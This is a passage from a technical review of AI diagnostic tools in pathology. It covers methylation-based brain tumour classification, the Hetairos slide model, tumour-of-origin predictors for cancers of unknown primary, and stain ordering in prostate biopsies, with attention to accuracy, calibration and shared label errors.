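The team used additional gene tests to re-examine the 139 tumours whose methylation result contradicted the original diagnosis. It adopted the methylation diagnosis in 129 cases, 12% of all the tumours profiled, and kept the original diagnosis in ten. The new diagnoses raised the grade of 53 tumours and lowered the grade of 39. By this count, methylation was right in 93% of the contradictory cases. The team did not re-examine the 838 cases where the two diagnoses agreed, so it would not have found any mistakes that the pathologist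 and the classifier shared.

Later studies chose their patients differently. *DNA methylation profiling improves routine diagnosis of paediatric central nervous system tumours* (Schepke, Löfgren and colleagues, 2022) studied Swedish children without selecting difficult cases. A neuropathologist who knew neither the original report nor the methylation result reviewed the cases where the two disagreed. *Multiomic neuropathology improves diagnostic accuracy in pediatric neuro-oncology* (Sturm, Capper and colleagues, 2023) enrolled 1,204 children, mostly in Germany. By contrast, *The central nervous system tumor methylation classifier changes neuro-oncology practice* (Karimi and colleagues, 2019) profiled only tumours that two senior neuropathologists were uncertain about.

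| Study | Tumours or patients | How often methylation changed the diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Capper and colleagues, own series | 1,104 | 12% |
| Capper and colleagues, five other centres | 401 | 12% (6–25% by centre) |
| Schepke and colleagues | 240 | 6% |
| Sturm and colleagues | 1,204 | 5%, counting only changes that would affect treatment |
| Karimi and colleagues | 55 | 84%, of which about a third were new subtypes or other molecular findings |

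The rate also varies between tumour types. Sturm and colleagues found discrepancies that mattered for treatment in 13.9% of high-grade gliomas but only 1.1% of medulloblastomas, a common childhood cancer of the cerebellum. In 21 of the 24 discrepant high-grade gliomas, the tumour looked aggressive under the microscope but had the methylation pattern of a lower-grade one. A median follow-up of two and a half years suggested that such patients lived longer than others with high-grade gliomas, so some may not need the most intensive treatment.

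Methylation can also reveal that a patient was treated for the wrong cancer. In *Prognostic significance of molecular subgroups in survival outcome for children with medulloblastoma*, a Malaysian study, 7 of 48 tumours treated as medulloblastoma were not medulloblastoma. Six of the seven patients died. Several of their actual cancers are often fatal even with the right treatment, so the study cannot show how many deaths a correct diagnosis would have prevented.

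### How Hetairos predicts the methylation class

In *Hetairos is a histology-based artificial intelligence model*, Jin, Shmatko and colleagues (2026) used more than 11,000 slides from 9,606 patients at 11 centres. They merged the 184 methylation subclasses into 102 subtypes that matter for diagnosis, then trained the model to predict a tumour's subtype from its slide.

Hetairos uses a foundation model called Prov-GigaPath to turn tiles into features, then combines them with attention, as described in the opening section. It can also use the patient's age and the tumour's location, which together raised accuracy from 71.8% to 75.0% in the Heidelberg tests. Hetairos averages the probabilities that ten separately trained copies of the network give for each of the 102 subtypes.

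Hetairos was trained to predict the probabilities that version 12.8 of the methylation classifier had assigned to each tumour, so it also learned any mistakes that were common in those training labels. The two classifiers share some developers. Felix Sahm, a leader of both projects, co-founded a company that sells methylation classifiers, so his declared commercial interest is in the test used to confirm the AI's reading.

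### What high confidence means

Jin and colleagues use the largest of the 102 probabilities as the software's confidence and describe anything above 0.5 as high. They tested Hetairos on 1,102 Heidelberg slides that were not in its training data and on 1,796 slides from elsewhere.

| Test slides | Confidence | Number | First choice correct | Correct answer in first three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heidelberg | High | 763 | 87.8% | 94.5% |
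| Heidelberg | Low | 339 | 46.0% | 71.4% |
| Other centres | High | 996 | 87.0% | 94.7% |
| Other centres | Low | 800 | 45.0% | 70.9% |

Overall accuracy fell from 75% in Heidelberg to 68% elsewhere, but accuracy within each confidence group hardly changed. Hetairos gave low confidence scores to 45% of the slides from elsewhere, compared with 30% of those from Heidelberg. This is useful because a hospital with different stains or scanners would see more low scores instead of more wrong classifications with high scores.

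If the other centres had ordered methylation testing only for low-confidence slides, they would have tested 800 of the 1,796 slides and could have corrected 440 of the 569 errors. The other 129 errors would have gone into reports unchecked.

The 87% is also an average over a wide range of scores. A classification that scores 0.98 is much more likely to be correct than one that scores 0.55, which a well-calibrated model would get wrong almost half the time. Jin and colleagues found that Hetairos was, if anything, slightly more accurate than its scores implied, and that accuracy rose with the threshold. A laboratory could therefore require a score of at least 0.9 before omitting a test, though it would then test more patients. The later discussion of lung cancer covers methods that choose the threshold to guarantee a maximum error rate.

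The main results also leave out many difficult tumours. Six of the outside collections had methylation results for 2,250 samples, and the team excluded 584 (26%) because their methylation score was 0.8 or lower. Without a clear methylation match, these samples had no reliable label for scoring Hetairos, but a hospital would still have to diagnose those patients.

### Where Hetairos is weak

Accuracy differs greatly between tumour types. The table shows results for some of the more common ones among the Heidelberg test slides, at all levels of confidence.

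| Methylation diagnosis | Slides | Correct | Main error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ependymoma, group PFA | 28 | 96% | One slide wrong |
| Glioblastoma | 219 | 93% | No single type above 2% |
| Oligodendroglioma | 39 | 90% | Glioblastoma, 5% |
| Benign meningioma | 79 | 86% | Intermediate meningioma, 11% |
| *IDH*-mutant astrocytoma | 81 | 72% | Glioblastoma, 15% |
| Medulloblastoma, group 4 | 26 | 69% | Medulloblastoma, group 3, 15% |
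| Intermediate meningioma | 35 | 57% | Benign meningioma, 40% |
| Diffuse midline glioma with an H3 K27 change | 25 | 36% | Glioblastoma, 24% |

At the other centres, 89 of the 129 high-confidence errors stayed within the right superfamily, but errors of this kind can still matter to patients. For example, astrocytoma with an *IDH* gene mutation and glioblastoma belong to the same superfamily, yet patients with the astrocytoma usually live longer and are treated differently.

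Childhood high-grade gliomas are a particular concern because Sturm and colleagues found that methylation was most likely to change treatment in this group. Jin and colleagues ran Hetairos on slides from that study. Of the tumours that looked high-grade, methylation had placed 40 in a lower-risk group. Hetairos put 15 of those 40 in the high-risk group, six of them with high confidence.

Accuracy is lower still when it is averaged over tumour subtypes, so that a rare subtype counts as much as glioblastoma. The *Peer Review File* published with the paper reports that, by this measure, Hetairos was right 47% of the time in Heidelberg and 39% elsewhere. All 12 subtypes with an average confidence below 0.25 had fewer than 20 training slides. Training the network on the rare examples more often, or varying their colours, did not improve results much.

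More slides will help with some types but probably not all. In extra experiments for the reviewers, Hetairos recognised pituitary adenomas almost perfectly after one or two examples, because they look unlike anything else in the collection. One group of adult high-grade gliomas was still difficult to recognise after 60 examples, and the software often confused it with glioblastoma.

### The contest with neuropathologists

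Jin and colleagues also gave 210 slides to five board-certified neuropathologists, who picked up to three diagnoses for each from a list of all 102 subtypes. Their first choice was correct in 30% of cases on average, with individual results from 18% to 36%, compared with 68% for Hetairos. When any of the three choices could count as correct, the neuropathologists averaged 50% and the best of them reached 70%, compared with 84% for Hetairos.

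The neuropathologists in the contest had only the H&E slide. Normally they also know the patient's age, where the tumour is and what the scan looks like, and they order stains before choosing between close alternatives. Many of the 102 options are molecular groups that a pathologist would never try to name from an H&E slide alone.

Rare tumours were also far more common in the set of slides than in a hospital's usual cases, because the set had one to three slides of each subtype. Hetairos had the advantage that these slides were stained and scanned like its training slides, since both came from the Heidelberg collection. It had also trained on thousands of slides labelled with the same categories. For subtypes with fewer than ten training cases, the neuropathologists did about as well as the software.

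The contest shows that experts do not use all the information H&E slides contain about methylation classes. A fairer test of clinical value would compare neuropathologists with and without Hetairos and give both groups the usual clinical details and stains.

### Thirteen confident errors

The most useful evidence comes from a silent trial, in which researchers run software on live cases without showing doctors the results. From August 2024 to June 2025, the Heidelberg team ran Hetairos on 210 tumours that needed molecular testing. The researchers compared its classifications with the pathologists' integrated diagnoses, which were based on microscopy, IHC, methylation and sequencing.

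Hetairos gave high-confidence readings in 133 cases, and 120 of them (90%) were correct. Of its 77 low-confidence readings, 35 (45%) were correct. A hospital that accepted every high-confidence reading without a further test would have given 13 patients the wrong diagnosis. With only 133 cases, the true error rate for high-confidence readings could be from about 6% to 16%.

Six of the 13 errors were among the 106 tumours with a high methylation score, meaning that methylation gave a clear answer. The other seven were among the 27 tumours with a low score. The error rate was therefore 6% in the first group and 26% in the second, although Hetairos was confident in both. Some tumours are evidently difficult for both methods, so methylation is less helpful for the tumours where the software most needs checking.

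The published counts are enough to reconstruct the results for those 27 cases. Hetairos and the best methylation match agreed in 18, of which 16 were right and two wrong. They disagreed in nine, of which Hetairos was right in four, methylation in three and neither in two. Adding the 106 clear cases gives a real version of the hypothetical table in the opening section.

| High-confidence readings | Methylation disagrees | Methylation agrees | Total |
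|---|---|---|---|
| Hetairos wrong | 11 | 2 | 13 |
| Hetairos right | 4 | 116 | 120 |
| Total | 15 | 118 | 133 |

Methylation would have disagreed with 11 of the AI's 13 wrong readings and with four of its correct ones. The AI reading was right in 98% of the cases where the two methods agreed and wrong in 73% of those where they disagreed.

These figures somewhat overstate methylation's performance. For the 106 clear cases, the researchers scored Hetairos against the methylation diagnosis, so methylation was counted as correct in all of them. The table also counts the best match when its score was low, although a laboratory that follows the recommended threshold would not report such a match. Without those matches, methylation would expose only six of the 13 errors.

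The remaining seven would need a different test, most likely sequencing. Sturm and colleagues sequenced 214 childhood tumours that methylation had failed to classify or had matched to normal tissue. They found a *BRAF* V600E mutation in 25, a *KIAA1549–BRAF* fusion in 22, an *IDH1* mutation in eight and the H3 K27M mutation in two. Each finding narrows the diagnosis considerably, and some suggest a drug treatment.

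Jin and colleagues estimate that methylation profiling costs about €400 per case. Testing all 133 high-confidence tumours would cost about €53,000, or €4,800 for each of the 11 AI errors that profiling contradicted. That is little compared with the cost of treating a patient for the wrong brain tumour, although some errors would not have changed treatment. Hetairos costs €1–2 per case, not counting the scanner.

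Speed is a stronger argument for using the software. Hetairos takes 12 minutes once the slide has been scanned, and its result is usually available within two days of the sample's arrival. Patients who needed molecular tests waited about 16 days for an integrated diagnosis. A hospital could use the early reading to plan, but wait for the molecular result before starting treatment that depends on the tumour type.

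### When methylation gives no answer

Methylation often fails to settle a diagnosis. Capper and colleagues found no match for 12% of tumours, and 21% of those in Sturm and colleagues' study had no confident class. The share left unclassified depends partly on the score a study requires. Capper and colleagues used a threshold of 0.9, Schepke and colleagues 0.84 and Jin and colleagues 0.8, so a tumour that scores 0.85 would count as classified in the last two studies but not in the first.

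The rate of confident matches also depends on which samples a study counts. *Use of DNA Methylation Profiling as a Molecular Classification Tool* tested version 12.8 of the classifier on 182 childhood tumours in a middle-income country. It reports a confident match to a tumour family for 82.8%, excluding 19 samples that matched normal tissue. Including those samples lowers the rate to 74%.

A tumour can get a high methylation score for the wrong diagnosis. In Schepke and colleagues' study, one child's tumour scored 0.99 for pleomorphic xanthoastrocytoma, which is usually less aggressive than glioblastoma. The reviewing neuropathologist found none of the microscopic features that diagnosis requires and called the tumour an epithelioid glioblastoma, a type with a similar methylation profile. Further testing found a *TRIM24–NTRK2* fusion. If AI software had correctly read this slide as glioblastoma,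 a laboratory that always trusted methylation would have overruled it.

A methylation match to normal tissue does not rule out a tumour. *Diagnostic accuracy of neuropathological assessment across different diagnostic settings for high-grade gliomas* reports a sample in which the pathologist saw a dividing cell and some signs of growth, but methylation indicated tumour-free brain. The study used methylation as its reference standard, so it counted the pathologist as wrong. That may be correct, but Weber and colleagues' three gliomas that matched normal tissue show that a sparse tumour can give the same result. Checking the same array data for gained or lost stretches of DNA, or testing for a mutation, would help distinguish a sparse tumour from tumour-free brain.

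Jin and colleagues tested whether Hetairos could help when methylation scores were low. In 50 such cases, where other molecular tests had established the diagnosis, Hetairos was right in 27 and the best methylation match was right in 20. Hetairos was still wrong in almost half of these cases, and in a third of those where its confidence was high.

Hetairos was much more accurate on samples that were too small for methylation profiling. It was right in 76 of 96 such samples, many of them needle biopsies, including 64 of the 65 high-confidence cases but only 12 of the 31 low-confidence ones. A small sample can still show a typical tumour clearly, whereas a low methylation score often means that the tumour is unusual or that the sample contains little of it.

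In both groups, another test, such as a mutation or fusion test, had eventually diagnosed every patient's tumour. Tumours that remained undiagnosed were not included, and Hetairos may do worse on them. The result of 64 out of 65 therefore does not justify relying on the software whenever tissue runs out.

An AI reading can still help the pathologist make better use of the remaining tissue. If Hetairos suggests a diffuse midline glioma with high confidence, the pathologist can stain a single section for the H3 K27M mutation. The software also marks the areas that most influenced its answer, which may help the pathologist choose where to take DNA from.

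The AI reading cannot show that an *IDH* mutation is present. *Updates on the WHO diagnosis of IDH-mutant glioma* explains that this mutation is essential for diagnosing both *IDH*-mutant astrocytoma and oligodendroglioma. If molecular testing is unavailable or has failed, the pathologist adds "not otherwise specified" (NOS) to the diagnosis. A confident AI reading does not remove the need for that label, because nobody has tested the gene. In *AI Diagnoses Brain Tumors in Minutes Instead of Weeks* (2026), a statement from the German Cancer Consortium, Sahm similarly describes Hetairos as a complement to molecular analysis, not a replacement.

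### Using a shortlist to choose one test

Hetairos may be more useful for its three most likely answers than for its first choice. On low-confidence slides from other centres, its first choice was correct 45% of the time, while its top three included the correct subtype 71% of the time. A pathologist who starts with three candidates instead of 102 can often choose between them with one or two inexpensive tests.

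If the list consists of glioblastoma, *IDH*-mutant astrocytoma and oligodendroglioma, the laboratory first stains one section with an antibody that recognises the most common mutant form of the IDH1 protein. A positive result rules out glioblastoma. FISH can then show whether the tumour has lost parts of two chromosomes, known as 1p and 19q. If both are missing, the tumour is an oligodendroglioma, and if they are intact, it is an astrocytoma. These tests take a few thin sections and a few days, which is less tissue and time than methylation profiling needs.

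This sequence would also correct the most worrying of the common errors in the table above, an *IDH*-mutant astrocytoma read as glioblastoma, but only if the stain were routine, even when Hetairos gave a high-confidence reading. The antibody misses the less common *IDH* mutations, so a negative stain does not prove that the tumour is a glioblastoma. Sequencing *IDH1* and *IDH2* can find those mutations.

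The correct answer is missing from the list in 29% of low-confidence cases, so the laboratory needs positive evidence for the diagnosis it chooses. It should not accept one candidate just because it has excluded the other two. If no targeted test gives a positive result that fits, the next step is methylation analysis or a broad sequencing panel, and the laboratory should keep enough tissue for it.

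No simple test can separate the candidates on some shortlists. Jin and colleagues describe methylation profiling as indispensable for separating the molecular subtypes of medulloblastoma, so a shortlist containing groups 3 and 4 still requires it. So does one containing high-grade astrocytoma with piloid features. A shortlist reduces testing most when its candidates differ by a single well-known marker.

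Nobody has yet measured the saving. A reviewer in the *Peer Review File* noted that the team had not tested Hetairos prospectively with pathologists who could see its output. Such a trial could give pathologists the shortlist for a random half of cases, then compare the number of tests, the tissue used and the time to diagnosis. Every tumour would also need methylation profiling and sequencing in the background, to count how often a targeted test had confirmed the wrong diagnosis.

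## Cancers of unknown origin: slide-based AI and gene expression tests

Doctors diagnose cancer of unknown primary (CUP) when they find a metastasis, a tumour that has spread from elsewhere in the body, but cannot find where it began through examination, scans or stains. CUP accounts for an estimated 1% to 5% of all cancers. Median survival is 7 to 11 months, according to *Deep Learning-based Computational Pathology Predicts Origins for Cancers of Unknown Primary* (Lu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020).

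Oncologists choose many drugs by the organ where a cancer started, so when the origin is unknown, most patients receive broad chemotherapy. Software can now suggest an origin from an H&E slide or from the tumour's RNA, but for most of these patients nobody learns the true origin.

### How far stains narrow the search

*Diagnosis and management of axillary lymph node metastasis* describes IHC as a central part of the standard work-up, alongside the patient's history, laboratory tests and imaging. The pathologist first uses stains to separate carcinoma, which arises from the cells that line organs, from lymphoma, melanoma and sarcoma. If the tumour is a carcinoma, the pathologist usually stains next for keratins 7 and 20, structural proteins whose pattern differs between organs. The result helps the pathologist choose which organ-specific markers to try.

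| Keratin 7 | Keratin 20 | Common sources | Stains to try next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Negative | Lung, breast, ovary, womb | TTF-1 (lung), GATA3 (breast), PAX8 (ovary and womb) |
| Negative | Positive | Large bowel | CDX2, SATB2 |
| Positive | Positive | Pancreas, stomach, bladder | GATA3 and uroplakin II (bladder) |
| Negative | Negative | Prostate, kidney, liver | NKX3.1 (prostate), PAX8 (kidney), arginase-1 (liver) |

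These tendencies have many exceptions, and several markers point to more than one organ. Tian, Liu and colleagues (2024) report in *Prediction of tumor origin in cancers of unknown primary origin* that even with about 20 stains, IHC identifies the origin in fewer than 30% of CUP cases. Pancreatic and bile duct cancers are hard to separate because they share most of their markers. Squamous cell carcinoma can start in the lung, skin, throat or cervix, and often looks and stains much the same wherever it began.

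### How a gene expression test assigns an origin

A metastasis usually keeps part of the gene activity of the organ it came from. To identify that organ, the laboratory extracts RNA from the tumour, measures the activity of a chosen set of genes, and compares the pattern with those of tumours of known origin.

The 90-gene test used in a Chinese trial discussed below gives each sample a similarity score for each of 21 tumour types. *Multimodal parameters for the diagnosis of putative primaries* explains that the type with the highest score becomes the presumed origin. The test's cutoff is 45%, and about 85% of the tumours in its validation data scored above it.

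GPSai, from the American company Caris Life Sciences, uses the activity of about 10,000 genes, mutations in 227 genes and the patient's sex. Ghani, Helmstetter and colleagues (2025), in *GPSai*, describe how 20 neural networks arrange the possible answers as a tree. The first network divides a total score of 1 among 26 broad cancer types, and the others divide each broad type's share among its subtypes:

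score of subtype = score of broad type × subtype's share within that type

If lung cancer scores 0.90 and the next network assigns 80% of that to adenocarcinoma, lung adenocarcinoma scores 0.72. The laboratory reports an answer that scores at least 0.55. Because the scores must add up to 1, only one broad type can reach that level, and a tumour whose type is not on the list still receives scores for the listed types.

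GPSai gave an answer for 96% of 21,106 tumours with a stated origin, and its first choice matched the submitted diagnosis in 95% of those cases. For metastases alone, the match rate was 93%. An RNA test from Tempus classifies tumours into 68 subtypes and was correct for 91% of those with a known primary, according to *Assessing the utility of molecular diagnostic classification for cancers of unknown primary*.

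For CUP itself, developers often report how frequently a test gives an answer, which does not show how often the answer is correct. GPSai gave an answer in 84% of 443 cases, and *Current status of development of methylation biomarkers* reports 87% for EPICUP, a test based on DNA methylation.

RNA tests also fail when the sample is too small or damaged. *Development and Clinical Utility of an H&E-based Tumor Origin Prediction Model*, an abstract about a Tempus product, cites failure rates above 20%. The product's developers assembled 93,770 slides covering 67 cancer subtypes to build a slide-based model that could support or substitute for the RNA test.

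### TOAD and its successors

TOAD (Tumor Origin Assessment via Deep Learning) was the first deep-learning system to predict a tumour's origin from a slide. Lu and colleagues at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston trained it on 17,486 slides covering 18 common origins. TOAD uses attention to combine the tiles of a slide, adds the patient's sex, and predicts both where the cancer began and whether the sample is a primary tumour or a metastasis.

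TOAD's accuracy depended heavily on how difficult the cases were. For CUP, the table shows how often it agreed with doctors' working diagnoses, which were based on stains, scans, the patient's history or an autopsy.

| Cases | Number | First choice matched | Match in first three |
|---|---|---|---|
| All test slides with a known origin | 4,932 | 84% | 94% |
| Cases sent from other hospitals | 662 | 79% | 93% |
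| Metastases with a known origin | 882 | 63% | 85% |
| Metastases that had needed five or more stains | 200 | 56% | 79% |
| CUP, working diagnosis fairly certain | 185 | 57% | 82% |
| CUP, working diagnosis uncertain | 105 | 37% | 62% |

The 84% in the top row mostly reflects primary tumours, on which TOAD was right about 88% of the time. Pathologists rarely need help finding the origin of a tumour that is still in its original organ. The 63% for metastases is a better guide to TOAD's practical value, though even that group includes many cases that pathologists had solved without any stain.

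TOAD's high-confidence answers also matched the diagnosis less often in CUP. On the main test set, 98.5% of its 2,440 answers with a confidence of at least 0.95 were correct. In CUP, it agreed with the working diagnosis in about 75% of the 53 cases where its confidence was at least 0.9. Some of the 13 disagreements may be mistakes in the working diagnosis. Even so, a laboratory could not use a threshold set on tumours of known origin to decide which CUP cases need no further testing.

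These figures come from the 2020 preprint. For the version published in *Nature* in 2021, *Integrating artificial intelligence into cancers of unknown primary diagnosis and treatment* reports 80% accuracy on outside cases. In 317 CUP cases, the model's first choice matched the working diagnosis 61% of the time, and one of its first three choices matched 82% of the time. The review calls this comparable to pathologists' performance, but agreement with a working diagnosis cannot establish that.

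According to the review, TOAD should also save stains and tissue. If it shortlists ovary, breast and lung, for example, the pathologist can stain three sections, for PAX8, GATA3 and TTF-1, instead of running a broad panel. Lu and colleagues illustrated this use with two cases, too few to measure a saving. The three-stain panel also relies on PAX8, one of the less dependable stains mentioned in the opening section.

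Later systems focus on narrower problems. *Deepath-SCC* (2026) covers only squamous cell carcinoma, assigning each tumour to one of five groups of origins. It reports an accuracy of 91% on internal test slides and 86% on external ones. The five groups do not include skin, although skin cancers account for many of the squamous tumours mistaken for lung cancer, as described below.

TORCH, by Tian and colleagues, analyses cells in fluid from the chest or abdomen, which doctors can often collect from patients too ill for a biopsy. It sorts samples into five categories: benign, or cancer of the respiratory, digestive, female reproductive, or blood and lymphatic system. Its first choice was correct in 82.6% of 27,337 test cases. Its top three choices included the correct category 98.9% of the time, but this is less impressive than it sounds because there are only five categories.

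Much of TORCH's accuracy comes from information other than the image. Accuracy fell to 68.9% when the researchers removed the patient's age and sex and the place where the fluid was collected. For example, if cancer cells come from a woman's abdominal fluid, an ovarian origin is more likely even before anyone examines the image, and TORCH uses that link. It may therefore be more likely to misclassify a cancer that has spread in an unusual way.

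Tian and colleagues also excluded 24,808 images of cancers whose origin had no supporting evidence. For one outside hospital, they estimated that TORCH's accuracy would fall from 86% to about 75% if it were wrong in every uncertain case. Few other studies in this field report such a lower limit.

Four pathologists scored between 43% and 70% on 495 images, compared with 79% for TORCH. The two junior pathologists improved from 43% to 62% when they could see TORCH's answers, although on a different set of images. They would have scored higher by accepting every answer, so they evidently rejected many correct ones. A confirming stain might have helped them decide which answers to trust, but the experiment did not include one.

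### When a molecular test contradicts the diagnosis

Caris runs GPSai on every tumour it receives for molecular profiling, including those that arrive with a settled diagnosis. Ghani and colleagues reported results for 80,308 cases from March to October 2024. Pathologists opened a formal query in 957 of them (1.2%), usually because GPSai gave a score of about 0.90 or more to one origin and the submitted diagnosis named a different origin or none.

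The laboratory generally changed a diagnosis only when other evidence supported GPSai's answer. This could be a diagnostic stain, a scan, a characteristic gene fusion, viral genetic material or a mutational signature (the pattern of DNA damage left by a cause such as sunlight or tobacco). None of these was an input to the model. Without such evidence, the report included GPSai's answer and left the decision to the treating doctor.

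| Result | Cases |
|---|---|
| Formal queries | 957 |
| Diagnosis changed | 704 |
| – originally CUP | 404 |
| – originally a named cancer | 300 |
| Diagnosis not changed | 253 |

Some of the 253 unchanged cases may have lacked supporting evidence, and in others the doctor may have followed GPSai without asking for a new report, so the unchanged cases are not necessarily false alarms.

Most disagreements between GPSai and the submitted diagnosis never led to a formal query. GPSai's classification matched the submitted diagnosis in 95.4% of 72,421 tumours with a stated origin and differed in roughly 3,000. At most 553 of these led to a query, and 300 to a new diagnosis. Nobody knows how many of the others were GPSai errors and how many were wrong diagnoses. GPSai also predicted an origin for 3,159 of 3,850 CUP cases, but the laboratory changed the diagnosis in only 404.

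Of the 704 patients with a new diagnosis, 606 became eligible or ineligible for at least one drug. Ghani and colleagues worked this out from drug labels and had no record of the treatment patients received. They also surveyed the doctors who had received a query, and 52 of the 97 who replied said it had changed their treatment plan. Only about one in ten replied, and those who found the result useful may have been more likely to reply. Ghani and colleagues all worked for Caris, which sells the test.

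In a second Caris study, Evans, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) searched 3,958 tumours submitted as squamous cell carcinoma of the lung and confirmed that 123 (3.1%) were something else.

| Corrected diagnosis | Cases | Main evidence besides GPSai |
|---|---|---|
| Skin cancer | 50 | Mutational signature of ultraviolet light |
| Head and neck, cervical or similar cancer | 33 | Human papillomavirus |
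| Bladder or other urinary tract cancer | 20 | Stains for GATA3 and uroplakin II |
| Thymic carcinoma | 15 | Stains for CD5 and c-KIT |
| Other | 5 | Not specified in the abstract |

In 92 of the 123 patients, the medical history or other clinical findings fitted the new diagnosis. The pathologist might therefore have caught some of these errors earlier with more information, for instance about a previous skin cancer. The preferred first treatment changed for 88 patients. Cipriano (2026) notes in *Using AI to Differentiate Primary Lung Squamous Cell Carcinomas From Metastases* that Caris funded this study too.

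Data from another company's sequencing test suggest that some skin cancers are mistaken for lung cancers. Ross, Pavlick and colleagues (2026), in *Use of UV mutational signatures to distinguish between cutaneous and pulmonary primary*, examined 10,146 presumed squamous lung cancers profiled by Foundation Medicine. They found the ultraviolet mutational signature in 253 (2.5%). Sunlight does not reach the lung, so these tumours probably began in the skin.

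However, Ross and colleagues found the signature in only 46% of 1,761 known squamous skin cancers, so its absence does not prove that a tumour began in the lung. If the signature is also present in 46% of those that spread to the lung, the 253 cases would correspond to about 550 misdiagnosed skin cancers, or more than 5% of the total. This is a rough estimate, because skin cancers that spread may differ from the rest.

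### Agreement without a known answer

Evidence such as sun damage or a virus is valuable because, unlike most comparisons in this field, it does not depend on an earlier pathologist's opinion. GPSai learned from the diagnoses that hospitals submitted with their samples, and slide-based models learn from similar records. If pathologists often mistake one cancer for another, both can learn the same mistake.

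This could happen with bile duct and pancreatic cancer. When GPSai predicted bile duct cancer, the submitted diagnosis agreed only 40% of the time. Ghani and colleagues point out that some of those submitted diagnoses may be wrong, since the two cancers arise close together and are hard to tell apart with stains. More training data with the same uncertain labels would not settle whether GPSai or the submitted diagnosis was right.

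Shared mistakes can make two tests agree more often while making their agreement less reliable. Suppose a slide model and an RNA test each classify 80% of tumours correctly. The table compares a case in which their mistakes are unrelated with one in which half of each test's mistakes come from the same mislabelled tumours in the training data.

| | Unrelated mistakes | Half the mistakes shared |
|---|---|---|
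| Both tests right | 64% | 71% |
| Both give the same wrong answer | At most 4% | 10–11% |
| The tests agree | 64–68% | 81–82% |
| Correct when they agree | At least 94% | About 87% |

The second pair of tests would score higher in a study that measured only agreement. To tell the two situations apart, researchers need cases whose origin later becomes certain.

*Cancer of unknown primary*, a 2025 review, reports that molecular predictions prove correct in about 75% of the few patients whose primary tumour eventually appears. This is well below the accuracy most developers report for tumours of known origin. These patients may not be typical, since they lived long enough for the tumour to appear and someone kept looking for it.

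Early studies accepted much weaker confirmation. In *Identification of tissue of origin in carcinoma of unknown primary*, Monzon, Medeiros and colleagues (2010) tried a 1,550-gene test on 21 CUP samples and got a clear answer for 16. Ten fitted the origin doctors already suspected, and the researchers judged the other six "plausible". Many answers would be plausible for a cancer that has spread widely, so that judgement is weak evidence of accuracy. One author worked for the company that made the test.

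### Whether treating the predicted origin helps

Randomised trials don't need to establish where the cancer began, because they can measure whether patients do better. One group receives treatment for the origin that a molecular test predicts, and the other receives standard broad chemotherapy.

| Trial | Measure | Treatment for predicted origin | Broad chemotherapy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hayashi and colleagues, Japan (2019) | Alive at one year | 44% | 55% |
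| GEFCAPI 04, mainly France (2019) | Median time before the cancer grew or the patient died | 4.6 months | 5.3 months |
| Fudan CUP-001, China (2024) | Median time before the cancer grew or the patient died | 9.6 months | 6.6 months |

The differences in the first two trials were small enough to be due to chance, so neither showed a benefit or a clear harm. The Chinese trial, which used the 90-gene test, found a statistically significant delay in disease progression. Median overall survival was also longer, at 28.2 months compared with 19. *Multimodal parameters* calls this gain clinically meaningful but claims statistical significance only for the delay in progression.

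The trials' results may differ because they used different tests, drugs and patients, and because a correct prediction helps only if the predicted cancer has a treatment that works better than broad chemotherapy. For some cancers, such as pancreatic cancer, that advantage is small. Ghani and colleagues note that the benefit seems greatest when the prediction is highly accurate and the tumour type responds well to treatment. Whether a trial found a benefit therefore does not establish how accurate its predictions were.

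No comparable trial has tested treatment guided by slide-based AI. Tian and colleagues looked back at 391 patients with CUP and compared those whose treatment happened to fit TORCH's prediction with those whose treatment did not. Median survival was 27 months in the first group and 17 in the second. The difference remained after adjustment for age, sex, predicted origin and number of metastases, but the analysis did not adjust for patients' general health at the start. Tumours that behaved typically may also have been easier for doctors to match with the right treatment and for TORCH to recognise.

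Some patients may benefit from molecular testing even if their cancer's origin stays unknown. Pan (2026), in *Molecularly guided therapy may improve outcomes in patients with unfavourable cancer*, summarises a trial in which doctors chose drugs to match changes in the tumour's genes, whatever its origin. Patients treated this way went longer without progression than those on standard platinum chemotherapy. When little biopsy tissue is left, sequencing that could identify a drug target may therefore be a better use of it than another stain to confirm a predicted origin.

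## Prostate biopsies: using AI to decide which slides need a stain

Men with suspected prostate cancer usually have a needle biopsy, and a pathologist checks the thin cores of tissue for cancer. When the H&E slide leaves doubt, the pathologist orders an IHC stain. *Artificial intelligence for advance requesting of immunohistochemistry in diagnostically uncertain prostate biopsies* (Chatrian, Colling and colleagues, 2021) cites rates of 25% to 50% of cases. One stain is cheap compared with methylation profiling, but laboratories order so many that the costs and delays add up. Researchers have therefore tried using software to pick out the slides that need IHC.

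### What the basal-cell stain shows

A benign prostate gland has two layers of cells. The inner layer makes the gland's secretions, and a thin outer rim of basal cells separates it from the surrounding tissue. Invasive cancer nearly always lacks this rim. Basal cells are hard to recognise on an H&E slide. Nearby connective tissue cells can look like them, and so can cancer cells in crushed or poorly fixed tissue (Humphrey, 2017, *Histopathology of Prostate Cancer*).

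Antibodies can stain the rim of basal cells. One binds to p63, a protein in the cells' nuclei, and others bind to high-molecular-weight keratins in the rest of the cell. Suspicious glands with a stained rim are probably benign, but if no gland in the group has one, the group is probably cancer. Many laboratories add an antibody against AMACR, an enzyme that 80–100% of prostate cancers produce in large amounts. Up to 20% of benign glands also stain for AMACR, though usually more weakly.

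A lack of basal-cell staining indicates cancer, so a failed stain makes benign glands look malignant. As noted in the opening section, most faulty stains are too weak. The pathologist therefore checks that obviously benign glands on the same slide have stained properly.

Even with a good stain, some benign glands do not stain and some cancers do. Atrophy, a shrinkage of the glands that pathologists can mistake for cancer, includes scattered glands without basal cells in up to a quarter of cases. In adenosis, a benign crowding of small glands, about half the glands on average do not stain. A few rare invasive cancers stain for p63 but not for the keratins. Intraductal carcinoma, which grows inside existing ducts, keeps their basal cells, yet it usually accompanies aggressive invasive cancer.

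Some diagnoses remain uncertain after staining. Magi-Galluzzi (2025), in *Prostate Cancer*, lists confusing stain results among the reasons for a report of "atypical glands suspicious for cancer". Patients with such a report should have another biopsy within three to six months, which detects cancer in 40–50% of them.

The International Society of Urological Pathology (ISUP) recommends basal-cell stains for small groups of suspicious glands, but considers them unjustified when the tissue is obviously benign or cancerous. Some laboratories still stain every case to speed up their work, as Flach, van Dooijeweert and colleagues (2025) note in *Prospective Clinical Implementation of Paige Prostate Detect Artificial Intelligence Assistance*.

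### Ordering the stain sooner

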